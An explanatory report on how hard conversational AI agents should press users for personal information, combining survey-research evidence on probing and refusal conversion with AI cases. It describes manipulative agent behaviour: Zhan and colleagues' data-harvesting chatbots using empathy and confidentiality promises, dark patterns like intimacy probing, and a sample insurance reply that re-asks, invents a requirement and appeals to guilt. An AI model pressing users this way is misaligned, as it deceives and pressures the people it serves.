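# How hard should goal-directed conversational agents push users for personal information?

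## What counts as pushing for personal information?

A goal-directed conversational agent is a program that talks with people in everyday language to reach an outcome its operator has instructed or trained it to pursue. Often the goal is to obtain information about the person, such as their symptoms, budget, opinions or income. Most new agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation. Elicitation means obtaining information from a person through conversation, openly or covertly. Doctors, census takers, salespeople and detectives used it long before conversational agents existed.

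If an agent drops a question at the user's first pause, it leaves gaps that may cause the user to miss out on a benefit or a correct diagnosis. But continuing to ask can cause over-disclosure, which means that someone gives more personal information than the task needs, or more than they would endorse on reflection. A persistence limit is a rule on what information an agent may seek after the user hesitates or refuses, how often it may ask, and by what means. Writing such a rule requires first defining what counts as pushing.

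### Who asks, and who benefits

Intake assistants collect facts before a professional sees the person. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's system AMIE chatted with 100 patients in the days before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asks about the complaint, the symptoms and the relevant history, keeps track of what information is still missing, and bases its next questions on that. The clinician receives the transcript and a summary before the visit. Patient and clinician both benefit from full answers, so asking twice is probably easiest to defend here, even though the questions are intimate.

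In sales, the company's interests differ from the caller's. The American online insurance broker eHealth uses AI voice agents to gather callers' personal information, initial eligibility and plan preferences. According to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*, the company wanted a system that could screen incoming calls, qualify prospects and pass them to licensed agents without extra staff. The caller gets a shorter wait, but the company gets a sales lead that is worth something to it even if the caller would have done better elsewhere.

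AI interviewers collect opinions and experiences. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, built one to survey people about how they use AI and how it affects them. It said it wanted to improve its products and understand AI's place in society. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. The company told users beforehand that it would use the answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. When an interviewee skips a question, usually only the researcher loses anything.

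Personalising assistants ask users about themselves to tailor later replies. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with a fitness adviser whose best recommendation depends on the user's age, personality and injuries, and with a teacher that must find out a student's learning style. The user benefits, provided that the assistant uses the answers only to tailor its advice.

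Companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, may ask about relationships, moods and family. They have no form to complete, so there is no point at which they have enough information. In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry asking chatbot companies how they make money from user engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. A question about sleep is routine from an intake assistant, but from a companion it may serve mainly to keep the user talking.

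### The parts of pushing

Developers used to set a chatbot's persistence as a number. For chatbots built with the Amazon Lex service, AWS's *PromptSpecification* requires a "maxRetries" value from 0 to 5, which is the maximum number of times the bot tries to elicit a response with a given prompt. An agent built on a language model needs no such setting and can reword a question indefinitely, or add a reason, a compliment or a warning. The number of attempts alone no longer describes how hard it pushes, but an observer with a transcript can record several aspects of its persistence separately.

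| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Every request for the item, in any wording | "And roughly what does your household earn?" |
| Re-asks after refusal | Requests that follow a refusal of the same item | "Could you give me just a ballpark?" |
| Sensitivity | The harm or embarrassment that exposure could cause | Immigration status, as against a postcode |
| Several questions at once | The number of items in one message | "What do you earn, what does your wife earn, and is there any other income?" |
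| Stated reasons | Whether the agent gives a reason, and whether it is true | "Income decides whether you get a subsidy." |
| Conditions | What the agent withholds until it has the answer | "I can't help unless I know your income." |
| Emotional appeals | Praise, guilt, worry or sympathy attached to the request | "I'd hate to see your kids go without cover." |
| Concealment of the purpose | The gap between the apparent and the actual reason for asking | Small talk about jobs that serves to estimate earnings |

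To keep its counts accurate, this report distinguishes probes from re-asks. A probe is a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more about the pain?", that the agent asks because the first answer was missing, vague or incomplete. A re-ask is a further request, in any wording, for something the user has already declined to give. Asking "Just a ballpark?" after a user declines to reveal their income is a re-ask, even if a range is arguably a different and smaller item, because a range reveals some of what they withheld.

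Personal information can be sensitive whether or not a service needs it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs HealthCare.gov, where many Americans buy health insurance, asks for both kinds in its *Application for Health Coverage & Help Paying Costs*. CMS labels the questions on race and ethnicity "optional" and notes that the answers affect neither eligibility nor costs. Household members who do not need coverage can leave out their immigration status and Social Security number. Income is sensitive too, but CMS needs it to work out financial help and explains this under the heading "Why do we ask for this information?"

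Giving a true reason for a request once helps the user decide whether to answer, but repeating it after each refusal is pressure, even though the reason is still true. When an agent makes its help conditional on an answer, it also matters whether the help actually requires that information. For example, an insurance adviser may be unable to calculate a subsidy without an income figure, but if it refuses to discuss insurance at all without one, the adviser or its operator has made up the requirement.

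Pushing can look like helpfulness. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) catalogues "dark patterns" in language models, meaning manipulative or deceptive ways of steering users, whether or not a developer intended them. One is "interaction padding", which includes excessive follow-up questions that prolong the exchange. Another is "unprompted intimacy probing", in which an agent raises emotionally personal topics that nobody had brought up. The paper also describes agents that infer a user's beliefs or preferences from long conversation. An agent can do this without making any direct requests, so counting questions would not capture every pattern.

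### Gentle in tone, hard in effect

An agent's rudeness is a poor guide to how hard it is pushing. An agent that asks "Income?" and moves on to the next item when the user declines is curt, but it has hardly pushed. One that apologises and sympathises but returns to the subject four times has pushed much harder.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built three versions of a chatbot designed to collect personal information. They told the first to ask for it openly in every interaction. The second gave the user something useful, such as a list of book suggestions, and then asked. The third, "reciprocal" version also responded with empathy, validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality and no judgement. Chatbots with such instructions obtain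 more personal data than ordinary ones. Users would most likely call the reciprocal version the kind one, although it was designed for the same purpose as the other two.

Shi and colleagues argue that praise, validation and intimacy can create pressure similar to "confirmshaming", but without the unpleasant feeling. Confirmshaming is the website trick of making people feel bad for declining ("No thanks, I don't like saving money"). Survey researchers use a broader term, interviewer effect, for any difference in answers caused by who or what asks the question and how. Warmth can cause such effects, so a transcript reader should record it separately from the number of requests and not treat it as an excuse for those requests.

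### Four responses that are not the same

When an agent asks for household income and gets no figure, the user may be telling it any of four things.

The user may not know their income and say, "Honestly, no idea, my shifts change every month." A way to estimate it would help. According to *What to include as income*, a page on HealthCare.gov, applicants should make their best estimate for the year and can update it if things change. The CMS form has a box to mark if income will be hard to predict.

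A user may instead not understand the question, and ask, "Is that just me, or my daughter's wages as well?" Survey methodologists disagree about how an interviewer should respond. In the standardised approach, as Conrad and Schober (2000) describe it, interviewers use neutral probes and leave respondents to interpret the question themselves, so that no interviewer biases the answers. They cite Suchman and Jordan for the opposing view, that interviewers should be free to use whatever words convey what the designers meant, as long as they don't unduly influence the answer. The second view seems clearly better for an insurance application, because "household income" has an official meaning there, and applicants left to interpret it themselves may report the wrong figure. It usually covers the tax filer, a spouse and any tax dependents, including those who don't need insurance, and excludes child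 support and gifts.

A user who hesitates, for example by asking "Hmm. Do you really need that?", has not yet decided whether to share the information. Gallup, the polling company, treats initial hesitation as a natural occasion for a probe. An honest answer to the user's question may be the only probe needed.

A refusal is a sign that the user does not want to give the information. It can be explicit ("I'd rather not say") or indirect ("Can we just look at the plans?"), and an agent that scans only for the word "no" will miss the indirect kind. Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse, a missing answer from someone who answers other questions, from refusal of the whole interview. Refusal conversion is their term for going back to a person who declined a survey to try to obtain the interview. An agent that returns to a declined question in the middle of a conversation does something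 similar on a smaller scale, except that the user is still there and still wants help.

A vague reply such as "Enough to get by" could come from someone who doesn't know the figure or from someone who is politely declining to give it. Under the survey firm PRC's script for vague answers to rating questions, the interviewer repeats the scale and, if the respondent still names none of the options, marks "Don't Know" and moves on. This ends the asking, but it may record a refusal as a lack of knowledge. Gallup, in its work on probing, likewise put "don't know" and "refused" into one category. Combining them may not matter much for a survey's totals, but it matters for an agent deciding what to say next, because offering to help with an estimate is useful to someone who doesn't know but amounts to asking again if the person has declined.

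### "I'd rather not say"

Suppose an insurance agent is a chatbot helping someone in the United States choose a health plan for 2027. Sign-up opened on 1 November in most states (Appleby, 2026, *Shopping for an ACA Plan This Year?*), and the more generous subsidies of recent years ended with 2025. The agent asks what the household expects to earn next year, because eligibility for a subsidy depends on that income. The user replies, "I'd rather not say."

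A user's answer about income can affect how much money they receive or owe. Gaba (2026) notes in *Hobbling towards Enrollment* that eligibility for the subsidy ends at 400% of the federal poverty level, and that there is no longer a cap on how much of the subsidy a household may have to repay if its income is higher than estimated. A user who doesn't answer may miss out on help, but one who guesses low to end the questioning may get a bill at tax time, which is worse than leaving the answer blank.

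If a user declines to share their household income, the agent could reply, "That's fine. We can compare plans without it, and you can check for a subsidy later if you want to." This is accurate. According to CMS's *Marketplace Application Essentials*, a course for people who help others enrol, household income is required only from people applying for help with costs, and anyone can view general plan information at any time. HealthSherpa's *Applying for a subsidy* explains that consumers who answer "No" to financial assistance on its enrolment site can still buy coverage, and that the application then leaves out the subsidy sections.

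It could also explain once and leave the choice open: "No problem. I asked because income decides whether you can get help with the premium, and a best estimate is enough. Would you like to give one, or shall we look at plans at full price?" This includes a re-ask by the definition above, but it also gives a true reason and a real way out. Whether it respects the refusal depends partly on what the user already knew. The explanation is useful if they had no idea that a subsidy was at stake; otherwise, they have only been asked again.

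Or the agent could press: "I totally understand, lots of people feel shy about money! But I can't find you a plan unless I know, and I'd hate for your family to miss out. Is it more or less than $60,000?" The wording isn't harsh, but the agent asks again, falsely claims it can't find a plan without the answer, appeals to guilt, and narrows the question until a single word would give the information away.

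### Where the agent's goal comes from

An agent can give any of these replies without wanting anything in the human sense. Shi and colleagues attribute such replies to design choices and training, and explicitly decline to ascribe intent to the model. Developers can give a language model a goal in three main ways.

The quickest way to give an agent a goal is through the system prompt, which Anthropic describes as a set of overall instructions for how the model should work. The operator writes it in ordinary language, and the user normally does not see it. Anthropic's interviewer received its research goals this way. Brodeur and colleagues adapted AMIE to the clinic with prompts and a sequence of conversation phases, using a general model with no medical fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues needed only system prompts to make their data-seeking chatbots. For the insurance adviser, the prompt might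 read, "Collect household size, ages, postcode and income before recommending a plan." The word "before" makes the recommendation conditional on collecting those details. The prompt includes no instruction for handling a refusal, so the model's response depends on its training.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples so that its replies resemble them. If the examples are transcripts of top salespeople who keep asking a question until the customer answers, the model learns to do the same along with learning about the product, even if nobody instructs it to be persistent.

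In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, some procedure gives them a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements of replies, usually through a second model trained to predict those judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often run the practice conversations with simulated users, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user in training or testing. If training aims at the total score for a whole conversation, it can reinforce an awkward question in the second turn that leads to a higher score in the tenth. A reward can also favour asking for its own sake, as Wan and colleagues designed theirs to do.

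If a system prompt tells an agent to push for personal information, an operator can read the instruction and rewrite it in a minute. A habit learned through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is spread across billions of model parameters, and the practical way to find it is to decline a question and see what the agent does next.

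## Does asking again give survey researchers better answers?

Survey organisations have long had to decide what interviewers should do when a respondent says "don't know" or "I'd rather not say". Some have the interviewer ask one neutral follow-up question and, if that fails, record the answer as missing and move on. Others, including the European Social Survey, a large academic survey of attitudes, generally accept the first "don't know". Both policies have defenders because a follow-up can produce an answer but still do harm if that answer is a guess.

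### One probe after "don't know"

Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse*, tested this in face-to-face interviews with 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal. In each country the researchers randomly assigned 75% of respondents to a probing group and the rest to a control group. Everyone heard the same eight questions about welfare. For three, respondents gave estimates, such as how many of every 100 working-age people in the country lack money for basic necessities. The other five were statements to agree or disagree with, for example that most unemployed people don't really try to find a job. No question offered "don't know" as an option, but respondents could volunteer it.

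In the control group, the interviewer accepted a "don't know" and moved on. In the probing group, the interviewer told the respondent that the researchers were interested in their views, asked for "the answer that comes closest to what you think", and repeated the question. If the respondent said "don't know" again, the interviewer accepted it.

About half of the initial "don't knows" became answers after a probe. On the question people found hardest, about long-term sickness and disability, 88.1% of the probing group answered at once, 6.0% answered after the probe and 5.8% gave no answer. Because most people answered every question without help, the probes added only about 690 answers, or 2.6% of the group's responses. The burden was more widespread, since 21.5% of the group needed at least one probe within eight questions. Being probed did not seem to make people answer later questions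 more readily. Immediate answers were about as common in the probing group as in the control group, even on the last question.

Answers given after a probe differed from the rest. These respondents avoided the ends of the scale, and their most common choice for each of the five statements was "neither agree nor disagree".

### A worse answer or a different person?

When probed, someone with no real view may pick the middle option to get the interviewer to move on, which adds noise to the data. Kuha and colleagues call this a measurement effect. But people who hesitate may also hold more moderate views than people who answer at once, and the probe may have helped them express those views. That would be a selection effect and a reason to probe more.

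Random assignment alone cannot show whether probing produces better answers. People in the control group who said "don't know" gave no answer to compare with those that similar people gave after a probe. As other evidence of what hesitant respondents thought, the researchers used their answers to other questions on the same subject, many of which they had answered without a probe.

Two of the statements, for instance, were about whether welfare benefits are too low. Among people in the probing group who answered both at once, the answers had a correlation of 0.42, so people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Among people who answered one at once and the other only after a probe, the correlation was −0.44. This is suggestive, but some of these comparisons rest on as few as nine people. Kuha and colleagues therefore built a latent variable model, which treats an attitude as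 a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that affects several answers. It separates the two explanations in four steps:

1. The model links each answer to the underlying view. For the estimate questions, the equation is *answer = τ + λη + ε*. Here η is the respondent's general perception of how much need there is in the country, τ is the typical answer when η is zero, λ is how strongly the answer follows the perception, and ε is noise. For the agree–disagree statements, the researchers used a version suited to ordered categories.
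2. It sorts respondents by how they respond. The patterns of immediate answers, answers after a probe and missing answers fitted three groups, which the researchers labelled ready responders, reluctant responders and nonresponders. Reluctant responders often said "don't know" at first but nearly always answered after a probe, while nonresponders usually gave no answer even then.
3. It lets these groups hold different views. Membership of a group may depend on η, or on age, sex and education, which also help to predict η. If hesitant people really do have different opinions, the model can attribute the difference to them at this step.
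4. It estimates τ and λ separately for answers given with and without a probe, and tests whether they are equal. If probing only brought in people with different views, they should be. If they differ, two people with the same view give systematically different answers depending on whether the interviewer had to probe, which is a measurement effect.

The researchers found both effects on the estimate questions. People who perceived more need were more likely to leave questions unanswered, and differences in education and other background characteristics accounted for this. Probed answers also reflected the underlying perception less closely. For the question about basic necessities, λ fell from 1.98 in unprobed answers to 1.17 in probed ones, while the noise stayed about the same size. Among people of the same age, sex and education, the underlying perception therefore explains about 42% of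 the variation in unprobed answers and about 21% in probed ones. On the unemployment question, the difference between probed and unprobed answers was not statistically significant.

Results were worse for the attitude statements. The table shows the estimated chance that people with the same underlying attitudes would choose the middle option, and the strength of the link (λ) between attitude and answer.

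| Statement (paraphrased) | Middle option, no probe | Middle option, after probe | Link, no probe | Link, after probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unemployed people don't try to find work | 30% | 58% | 1.79 | 0.19* |
| Employees often pretend to be sick | 35% | 55% | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| Many poor people get less than their legal entitlement | 11% | 52% | 1.95 | −0.92* |
| Benefits are too low for people in real need | 5% | 53% | 1.86 | −1.93* |

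*Not significantly different from zero.

The starred figures are imprecise because few people needed a probe on any one statement. Kuha and colleagues could not rule out that these answers had no connection to the attitude, but the minus signs don't show that probing reverses opinions. They also checked whether people with middling attitudes were more likely to need a probe, and allowing for this left their conclusions unchanged. When they analysed the three countries separately, the effect on attitude statements appeared in all of them, but the effect on estimates was significant only in Portugal.

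Probing may also make answers to later questions less accurate. On two of the estimate questions, people who had received a probe earlier gave answers that followed their underlying perception less closely, even when they answered the new question immediately. This finding rests on little data.

Kuha and colleagues recommend against probing "don't know" on questions like these. They leave open what would happen with questions about behaviour or income, where they think the effect could be smaller or larger. This matters for an insurance agent because a person who is unsure of their household income can find a payslip, whereas a person with no opinion about people faking sickness has nothing to look up. The interviewers also offered only encouragement, so the experiment did not test a probe that helps the user work out the figure. Such a probe might well do better than one that asks for whatever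 comes closest.

### Gallup's case for probing

Gallup takes a more favourable view of asking again. Its interviewers probe once after a "don't know" or a refusal, with a neutral phrase such as "Just your best guess is fine", and then accept whatever the respondent says. In the summer of 2016, they recorded whether they had probed on each of five questions in about 26,000 American interviews. That October, they did the same for every question in about 460 interviews in Norway.

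In the American data, the share of respondents whom interviewers probed ranged from 7.1% on two health questions to 40.7% on whether people agreed that they were watching their spending very closely. The high figure is mostly due to the question's wording, because many people answered "yes" or "no" instead of "agree" or "disagree". Asking them to choose one of the offered words has little to do with overcoming reluctance. In Norway, interviewers probed most often on monthly household income, with 67.3% of respondents, followed by education at 45.7%.

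People who needed a probe gave systematically different answers. In the United States, 36% of them described their health as excellent or very good, compared with 52% of those who answered at once. Of the same two groups, 65% and 81% were satisfied with their standard of living. In Norway, 59% of the probed group thought it was a good time to find a job locally, compared with 38% of the others.

We can't tell from these results whether the probe changed anyone's answer. Gallup calls the exercise a series of experiments, but its interviewers followed their usual rule throughout and recorded when they probed. In both countries they had to probe older and less educated people more often. Such people often have worse health, so we would expect a gap in reported health between people who were probed and people who weren't, even if the probe had no effect. Another possibility is that people in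 poor health hesitated to admit it and the probe helped them do so. Or people under mild pressure may have picked a safe option near the middle, since "good" was more common after a probe (37% against 29%). Gallup's figures fit each of these explanations, because it compared answers one question at a time and didn't have a set of related questions like the one Kuha and colleagues used.

Even the direction of a difference can be ambiguous. Gallup reports that probed respondents were slightly less likely to approve of President Obama's performance, at 48% against 51%. But about 15% of the probed group still didn't say whether they approved or disapproved. Among respondents who did, approval was higher in the probed group, at about 56% against 52%.

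Still, the argument for probing is serious. If interviewers accept every first "don't know", they lose some of the people who find the questions hard. Kuha and colleagues also found that less educated and older respondents were more likely to hesitate. A survey that lets them drop out question by question will lean towards the views of younger and better educated people. An intake agent that gives up at the first pause could likewise serve confident users best, although the others may need more help. Some survey methodologists also believe that people often say "don't know" to save effort, and can give a considered answer if encouraged.

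Gallup goes further and concludes that probing makes its findings more valid, because they rest on a more representative group of people. That follows only if the extra answers are reasonably accurate. Gallup itself warns that people may guess or try to appease the interviewer. If an older respondent does this, the data include that person without recording their actual opinion. A few poor answers among thousands may hardly move a national average, as Kuha and colleagues acknowledge, but when an agent advises one person, other people's answers can't offset a wrong one.

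Gallup also says that probing is useful when it eases social pressure or lets someone voice an unpopular or private sentiment, and bad when the question is confusing or too private, or when the respondent has to guess. This standard is sensible, but Gallup did not clearly follow it in Norway, where its interviewers probed most on household income, a question the company says people often find particularly personal. The published figures don't show how many of those probes repeated the question.

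Neither Gallup nor Kuha and colleagues tried a second probe, so they couldn't compare one probe with two or three. The convention of probing once is therefore a working compromise between reducing missing data and preserving the respondent's patience.

### Refusing a question and refusing a survey

The interviewers in the three-country experiment did not probe refusals, which made up only 0.1% of responses, so its results cannot justify pressing someone who has refused to answer. Because someone who refuses usually knows the answer, asking again can work only by changing their mind or wearing them down, and a person who is worn down could make up a number.

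Most of the evidence on going back after a "no" comes from refusal conversion, in which researchers try again with people who have declined a whole survey. Dutwin, Loft and colleagues (2014) reviewed the practice in *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. They call it common and accepted, but they defend it on the grounds that survey firms use the word "refusal" loosely. In telephone surveys, more than half of recorded refusals may be people who just said hello and hung up. In other cases, someone else in the household answered, and the person the researchers wanted never heard the request. Calling back gives such people a chance to decide. The task force does not advocate trying to convert "clear refusals where a fully informed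 individual says they will not participate".

This defence does not apply well to a user who declines to state their income. The agent is already talking to the right person, who has heard the question. The user resembles the person who hung up only in that both may not know what the answer is for. The task force suggests treating a refusal as final once the right person has heard the purpose of the study, except perhaps where the researchers can offer something new to consider, such as a payment. Similarly, an insurance agent could explain why it asks, if it has not already done so.

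A researcher also risks more by repeating a refused question than by asking again after someone refuses the whole survey. Repeating the question could annoy the respondent and jeopardize the rest of the interview, whereas a researcher who has no interview has little to lose by trying again.

### What renewed attempts gain and cost

In landline telephone surveys, interviewers who try again with people who refused to take part typically persuade about 10% to 30% of them. According to Dutwin and colleagues, one analysis by Triplett and others found that persuading someone took almost five further calls on average. Many calls go unanswered, so the person may have been asked fewer than five more times.

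Survey firms usually wait before trying again with people who refused. In nine national surveys run from the University of Maryland, repeat attempts worked worst during the first six days after the refusal and better from the seventh day, and their success began to decline after the eighteenth. A randomised comparison in California found almost no difference between waiting one, two or three weeks. The advantage of waiting at least a week may partly reflect other things that happen late in a survey. A chatbot, by contrast, asks again within seconds, while the user still remembers why they said no.

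Converting refusals into interviews can be cheap. In the only cost comparison the task force found, Stec and Lavrakas calculated that an ordinary telephone interview cost about three times as much as one from a converted refusal. Firms already know that a number where someone refused reaches a household, whereas many new numbers don't. Another message from an AI agent costs even less, so cost won't limit how often it asks the way it limits a call centre.

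The benefit to accuracy is harder to find. In *Fieldwork effort, response rate, and the distribution of survey outcomes*, Sturgis, Williams and colleagues examined 541 questions from six British face-to-face surveys with response rates of 54% to 76%. They calculated what each survey's results would have been if the interviewers had stopped after one, two, three or five visits to each address. After one visit, the results differed from the final ones by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. The gap was 0.7 points after three visits and 0.4 after five.

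The researchers concluded that making many repeat visits and converting "soft" (hesitant or temporary) refusals are not cost-effective ways to reduce error. The evidence is stronger for the visits than for the refusals, because their records did not distinguish returns after a refusal from returns for an appointment or because nobody had been home. They also compared early results with the final sample rather than with true population values, so people who never took part could still differ from those who did. Dutwin and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion, that adding converted refusers usually changes overall averages very little but might matter more for small subgroups.

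People who agree to a survey after first refusing skip more questions, which is the clearest difference researchers have found in the quality of their answers. In 20 years of data from one telephone survey, Yan, Curtin and Jans found that more people left the income questions unanswered when a larger share of interviews came from people who had first refused. People who had first refused also reported fewer activities in a time diary and fewer purchases in a spending survey. But the task force found no evidence that these people's answers were less accurate in the three studies that could check them against records. Evidence is mixed on whether they take more shortcuts, such as giving every item the same rating.

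In two studies, people who took more contacts to interview gave slightly worse answers to some questions. Robins found in a 1963 study of adults who had received counselling as children that those who took several contacts were less likely to admit an arrest, though they were about as accurate on divorce and truancy. In a telephone survey of physicians by Schoenman and colleagues, 14% of those who took part within five calls did not report their income, compared with 17% of those who needed six to ten.

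One possible explanation is reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom. A person who gives in to the interview may take back some control by withholding their income. This fits the missing answers, but it fits less well with the finding that converted refusers are mostly as accurate as others. The comparisons also have the same weakness as Gallup's. People who value their privacy are probably more likely both to refuse a survey and to skip the income question, whether or not anyone presses them, so the studies are better evidence about reluctant people than about the effects of pressure.

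Dutwin and colleagues recount a hypothesis by Heberlein and Baumgartner that repeated mailings succeed partly because people feel guilty or decide that responding is easier than continuing to ignore the letters. If so, a higher response rate doesn't prove that people changed their minds about taking part. Similarly, a user who tells an agent their income after the third request may still not want to share it.

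The task force based its limits mostly on ethics. It advises firms never to recontact people who have given a "hard" refusal, for example by asking the interviewer not to call again or by threatening legal action, and it regards anger as a likely sign of one. It also advises against trying to convert a refusal more than once, though it knew of no evidence on how well successive attempts work. When the interviewer cannot tell which kind of refusal they have heard, the task force would rather lose an interview than upset someone. It would also leave conversion to experienced interviewers with special training, partly because telling a hard refusal from a soft one takes judgement. A language model that can phrase a polite request may still lack that judgement.

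### What the professional codes require

Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), participants may decide "without coercion" whether to take part, whether to withdraw and "whether to answer any question or item presented to them". The last of these is the most relevant here, because it lets people take part in a survey and still refuse a single question. The 2020 code already included the phrase "without coercion" (AAPOR, 2020). When members amended the code in June 2026, they added an explicit commitment to respect people's autonomy in deciding whether to participate.

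ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the international code for market and opinion research, begins its articles with the right to decline. Researchers must also let people withdraw at any time, and must limit the personal data they collect to what is reasonable and directly relevant to the research. With a few exceptions, such as quality checks, they must tell people if they plan to contact them again and seek their agreement. They must also ensure that vulnerable people are not "unduly pressured" to cooperate. The code now gives refusal more emphasis than the earlier version did. Dutwin and colleagues found neither "refuse" nor "refusal" in that version's 36 pages.

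Neither the AAPOR code nor the ICC/ESOMAR code forbids a second request outright. AAPOR lists "refusal conversion contacts" among the methods of gaining cooperation that researchers must disclose when they publish results, which implies that it accepts them. It also requires researchers to disclose the instructions they give to interviewers and chatbots, so a reader could learn whether an AI interviewer was instructed to persist. But neither code sets a maximum number of probes or re-asks in its rules on the treatment of participants, and AAPOR does not define coercion. A single "Just your best guess is fine" after a refusal would probably not count as coercion in the ordinary sense, but an interviewer could not tell from the AAPOR code whether a third request was acceptable.

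Both organisations wrote their rules for research, so those rules apply to an AI interviewer that surveys people about their opinions but not to an insurance adviser that asks about income to recommend a plan. AAPOR members do, however, pledge not to conduct sales under the guise of research.

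## Why do people tell some interviewers more than others?

Two interviewers can read out the same questions, follow the same rule about probing, and still get different answers. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how this happens at each stage of a survey, from listing households to processing replies. The stages that matter most for an agent that asks for personal information are getting someone to take part and getting them to answer.

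*Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interviewer bias from interviewer variance. Bias shifts answers in the same direction whoever does the interview, for example because people describe themselves more favourably when anyone is listening. Variance is the variation in answers that arises because interviewers differ. Researchers know much more about variance, since measuring bias usually requires knowing the true answers.

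### Who agrees to talk

In 2001, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked its face-to-face interviewers about their attitudes to refusals and persuasion. Durrant, Groves and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Interviewer Attitudes and Behaviors on Refusal in Household Surveys*, linked their answers to the results of six household surveys, in which 564 interviewers made contact with 17,701 households. They also had census records for nearly all the households, including those that refused.

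About 23% of the households refused. If an interviewer was one standard deviation worse than average at gaining cooperation, a household's odds of refusing rose by about a third. Differences between the households explained almost none of this increase.

Interviewers who felt confident of winning over reluctant people had fewer refusals. More than three-quarters of interviewers agreed that they should "always try to persuade even the most reluctant respondents", and those who agreed also had fewer refusals. Confidence made a difference on a demanding survey with a long questionnaire and a two-week spending diary, but no significant difference on a short one about employment. The techniques interviewers said they used on the doorstep, such as complimenting people on their house, did not predict refusals once the researchers allowed for other interviewer characteristics.

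Interviewers' confidence may partly be a result of past success, which makes this weaker evidence for persistence than it looks. The researchers allowed for pay grade and experience, which reduces that problem without removing it. They measured what interviewers believed about persuasion and whether people took part. They didn't measure how many times interviewers asked or how truthfully people answered afterwards.

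Similarity helped too. Refusals were less common when householder and interviewer both had a degree, or both had little education. Women were somewhat more willing than men to take part when the interviewer was a woman, though the evidence for this is weaker. To exploit such effects, survey managers have to find and schedule suitable staff, but the operator of a language model can simply instruct it to adopt each user's way of speaking.

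Olson, Kirchner and Smyth (2016), in *Do Interviewers with High Cooperation Rates Behave Differently?*, coded 433 recorded interviews by 19 interviewers in an American telephone survey that assigned phone numbers to interviewers at random. The interviewers with higher cooperation rates stumbled over their words on 21% of questions, compared with 35% for the rest. They also interrupted people slightly more often and were not consistently friendlier.

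This is only indirect evidence that sounding confident persuades people, because there were so few interviewers and the recordings were of the interviews rather than the initial request. Olson and colleagues also suspect that fluent interviewers give respondents less time to think. A text chatbot is always fluent, but its users can read and type at their own pace. Someone talking to a fluent voice agent may feel more hurried.

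### What interviewers do to the answers

In the same telephone survey, interviewers used neutral probes, such as repeating the question, on about 15% of questions. On about 6%, they used directive or otherwise inadequate probes, which can lead the respondent towards a particular answer. "So about $60,000, then?" would be a directive probe. Directive probes are especially risky when asking about income, because a reluctant person can end the discussion by saying yes.

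An interviewer's reactions can also steer people's answers. The telephone interviewers made an affirmative remark on about 39% of questions. If an interviewer says "great" after one answer and goes quiet after another, the respondent can learn which kind of answer is welcome.

People also guess what an interviewer wants to hear. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite a study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau in which respondents claimed better grades than they had achieved. In another study they cite, people were more likely to say that the federal government should do more to help African Americans when an interviewer asked them than when they answered without one. It is harder to know which answer to believe for opinions than for grades, which have a correct figure.

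Chang and Krosnick (2010) tested the interviewer's influence in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to answer questions on a computer or over an intercom. The computer group gave fewer answers that looked designed to make a good impression, and took fewer shortcuts. Their answers also had higher concurrent validity, meaning they agreed better with other measures they should be related to. This is better evidence than a count of admissions because it bears on whether the answers were accurate.

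### One interviewer for everyone

To see the effect of interviewer variance, we can split each answer into three parts: *answer = μ + b + e*. μ is the average that a large pool of interviewers would find, b is how much one interviewer shifts the answers of everyone they talk to, and e covers all other differences between respondents. The similarity of answers within one interviewer's workload, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from b.

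Interviewing more people averages out e, but only using more interviewers averages out b. If each interviewer does m interviews, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. It is how many interviews would give the same precision if interviewers had no effect. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values of ρ from 0.001 to 0.20 and higher, with medians typically below 0.02. The table shows the effective sample size for a survey of 1,000 people.

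| Interviews per interviewer | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 991 | 847 | 357 |
| 50 | 953 | 505 | 93 |
| 1,000 (one interviewer) | 500 | 48 | 5 |

If ρ is 0.02 and each interviewer does 50 of a survey's 1,000 interviews, the design effect is 1.98, so the survey is about as precise as one of 505 people without interviewer effects. If one interviewer does all 1,000, the design effect is 20.98 and the effective sample is about 48. More interviews by that person would hardly help, because one interviewer's effective sample can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 50.

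Survey organisations avoid this by spreading the work across many interviewers. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues recommend capping each interviewer at 10 to 50 interviews, depending on experience and training. They also suggest that a ρ below 0.05 needs no action, which is reasonable for workloads of that size but not for an interviewer who talks to everyone.

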